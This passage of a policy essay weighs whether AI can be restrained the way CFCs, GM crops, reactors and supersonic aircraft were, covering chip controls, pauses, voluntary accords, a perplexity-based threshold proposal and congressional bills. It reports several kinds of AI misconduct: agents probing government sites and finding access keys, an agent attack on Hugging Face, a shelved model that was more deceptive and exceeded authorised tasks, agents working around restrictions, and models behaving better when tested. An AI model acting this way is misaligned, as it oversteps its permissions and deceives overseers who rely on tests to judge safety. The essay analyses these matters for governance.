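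| Physical bottlenecks | Very large plants | Seed and farmland | Chemical factories | Large, expensive aircraft | Advanced chips for training, few obstacles to copying |
| Ease of detection | Easy | Easy, except for some gene edits | Possible from the air, but slow | Easy | Hard without access to the company |
| Military value | Indirect, through expertise | None | Slight | Slight for airliners | High |

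AI most resembles the other four technologies in that it has few leading makers and needs expensive equipment. It differs most in its military value and in how hard it is to see what its makers are doing.

The White House's voluntary accord on AI safety suggests how few companies matter most. Six agreed to its first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the other five build leading models. About as many companies dominated CFCs, but the accord leaves out Chinese developers, and AI is easier to copy than a chemical plant. Some companies, including the Chinese firm DeepSeek, publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending such models, and called for a crackdown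 on companies that train their models on an industrial scale using the outputs of other companies' models. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. A limit on AI would therefore have to come before someone trained a dangerous model.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people would be giving up. Nothing else does everything AI does, so giving it up entirely would be far harder than giving up nuclear power. But a limit on new models would leave existing ones in use, and for many purposes last year's model is a tolerable substitute for this year's. Drago proposes "augmentative" AI as another substitute, which would help people do a task instead of replacing them. He thinks it would need early support, as renewable energy did, because the market for such tools may shrink once many of their users have lost their jobs.

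AI's harms have become more visible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents had found access keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agencies said that no private information had leaked, and they found no damage. Such incidents alarm people, as the booms over Oklahoma City did, but they do not prove that something much worse will follow. In that respect AI is closer to CFCs in 1987, when governments acted before they had conclusive evidence.

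The best physical point of control is the advanced chips that companies use to train leading models. AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, which shows that a government can use this control. But American officials wanted to slow China, not AI as a whole, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips. Better algorithms also make chips a less reliable limit. A commentator from the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. If companies learned each year to get the same result from half as many chips, a fixed stock of chips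 would do the work of eight times as many after three years.

Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to learn that, whereas scientists could measure CFC-11 over Hawaii without a chemical company's permission. In *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to publish how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such access goes at present. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the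 information could help other developers. Companies need to check on each other because they compete, but competition also makes them reluctant to be open.

The military already wants AI badly enough to punish a company for withholding it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of their employees asked both companies to refuse the same two uses, as reported in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. If a rival accepts the work, Anthropic's refusal will have changed who supplies the Pentagon more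 than what the Pentagon can do.

The choice of cases also affects how hopeful the comparison with AI looks. RAND, an American research organisation, looked for lessons in nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The internet and encryption are mainly software, and the American attempt to restrict encryption failed. A trained AI model is a file, like an encryption program, but making a new leading model takes a great deal of equipment, as making nuclear fuel does.

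### Pauses and short delays

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had just set up his own AI company.

No leading company announced a pause in response to the letter, and the companies had strong reasons to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he also criticized the letter, so it probably did not change OpenAI's plans. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Nothing suggests that the letter slowed AI development, though it may have made later proposals easier to discuss.

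In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. The company said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

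This counts as restraint because OpenAI had a product to sell and competitors to worry about. People made the decision, and cost doesn't explain it. But self-interest might, since a deceptive model could harm OpenAI's customers and expose the company to lawsuits. If so, the decision would fail AI Impacts' strict test, which requires giving up a gain for the sake of others.

The restraint was also brief. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model, and could use a competitor's in the meantime. The delay improved the technology, much as the supersonic ban encouraged quieter aircraft, if the successor no longer had the faults that held back GPT-6.1, but it achieved very little if OpenAI just became more willing to accept those faults.

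OpenAI also stopped training its latest models in September, for the second time in three months. Condon reports that it promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The first pause followed a cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop for a while despite competition, but not that it could stay stopped while its competitors continued. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI's dangers.

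### Promises

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It covers how companies manage risks but does not limit what they may build. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so nobody knows yet whether the companies will do what they agreed to do.

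Even if they do, auditing does not limit what a company builds, since it could pass every audit with the models it would have built anyway. The accord could still matter later, because a limit will need people who can check compliance. Governments took a similar first step on CFCs in 1985, when they agreed to cooperate on research two years before they agreed on any cuts.

The CFC case is also a reason not to rely on promises alone. Despite its early pledge, DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only after governments had signed a treaty. Even a company that makes a promise sincerely may keep it only if a law makes its competitors do the same.

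OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer to a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to restrict how far it may surpass people. AI companies would agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. Jakub Pachocki had suggested how to measure such thresholds a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

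Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. To calculate its "loss", researchers take the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of pieces and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece *i*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives each correct piece a probability of one fifth, its loss is about 1.61 and its perplexity is 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

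One advantage of loss is that companies already use it, and publishing it allows some comparison between them. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where it stands, and Anthropic's chief science officer answered with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains why loss would make a poor limit by itself. It measures a model after the first stage of training and does not cover the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Kaplan argues that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If two companies stopped at the same loss and one then did ten times as much reinforcement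 learning as the other, its model might be far better at hacking, but the two would look equal under the limit.

Similarly, the FAA limited speed in 1973 because speed was easier to measure than sonic booms. A limit on perplexity would also restrict a convenient proxy for harm, but a weaker one than speed, because every supersonic aircraft makes a boom, while not every capable model is dangerous.

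The proposal is still far from an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those are the details that would reassure a rival. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. For the same reason, each player in Grace's game needs to know what the other will do.

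### Laws and bills

Some binding restraints on AI already exist, but they apply to particular uses and buyers. The European Union has banned social scoring and a few other uses of AI since February 2025, and American export rules restrict who can buy advanced chips. Neither set of rules limits how capable a model may become.

Proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

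Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a slow or divided regulator could hold up releases. Europe kept new GM crops out of its fields this way for more than two decades, mostly without banning them. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to step in against a particular model.

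The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the closest any of these bills comes to OpenAI's thresholds. It is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. This Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start over in the next Congress.

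An American law might also drive some work abroad, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort. The CFC treaty addressed this problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. A similar rule for AI could make access to advanced chips depend on accepting inspections. No such agreement exists, and it would have to include China.

### A technology that acts

METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that AI agents have exceeded their authorised tasks and worked around the restrictions on them. A system trained to complete a task may simply treat a restriction as another obstacle, so this behaviour does not imply that agents resent limits. Reactors, crops, chemicals and aircraft did not work around the limits on them, which makes some lessons from those technologies less reliable for AI.

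The most obvious difference is that a test may reveal less about an AI model than about an aircraft. An aircraft's sonic boom is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, so a fair test indicates how loud ordinary flights will be in similar conditions. But a model that can recognize a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Replacing a ban with a limit on the harm, as the FAA proposes for supersonic flight, is therefore riskier for AI. Every threshold in OpenAI's proposal depends on people being able to tell whether a model is safe, and the first is meant to depend on whether they can still monitor what models do.

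Correcting mistakes after they happen is also less safe with AI. Kelly recommends letting people use a new technology and watching the results, and Bauer thinks that resistance improves technologies by drawing attention to harm. Both assume that harm will develop slowly enough for people to respond. This was true of CFCs in the sense that they behaved in the air as chemistry predicted while governments argued for 13 years. An AI agent with access to other computers could spread a problem much faster, and might interfere with attempts to stop it.

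The need for skilled people has protected the world from some technologies, and AI may weaken that protection too. Human cloning would take a large team many years, so disapproval from colleagues and funders was an effective obstacle. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, because few people can advance the field and they can choose what to work on. But *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Once AI does most of that work, a company can continue even if many of its researchers refuse to take part.

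Other lessons don't depend on whether a technology can act on its own. Governments will still be tempted to cheat if nobody can check on them, and a ban in one country will still do less than a ban in all of them. Agents that ignore instructions may make restraint easier, because a government gains less from a weapon it cannot control. Grace makes this point about the payoffs of building AI. If it is likely to ruin whoever builds it, people have less reason to go first the more clearly they see the danger.

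People still decide whether to build AI systems. Training a leading model takes chips, electricity and money, and somebody has to approve the spending. Somebody also decides whether to connect an agent to the internet and which passwords to give it. In September OpenAI's managers decided to stop training, and the company says the training stopped.

Technology and Society criticises American politicians for describing AI as an outside force that people can only adapt to. Even those who want limits tend to talk about "guardrails" around the technology instead of asking for a different one. It is more tempting to talk this way when an agent goes beyond its instructions. But such an agent is out of control only in the sense that it did something its developers had not authorised. Its misbehaviour is not evidence that they couldn't have built it differently or chosen not to build it.
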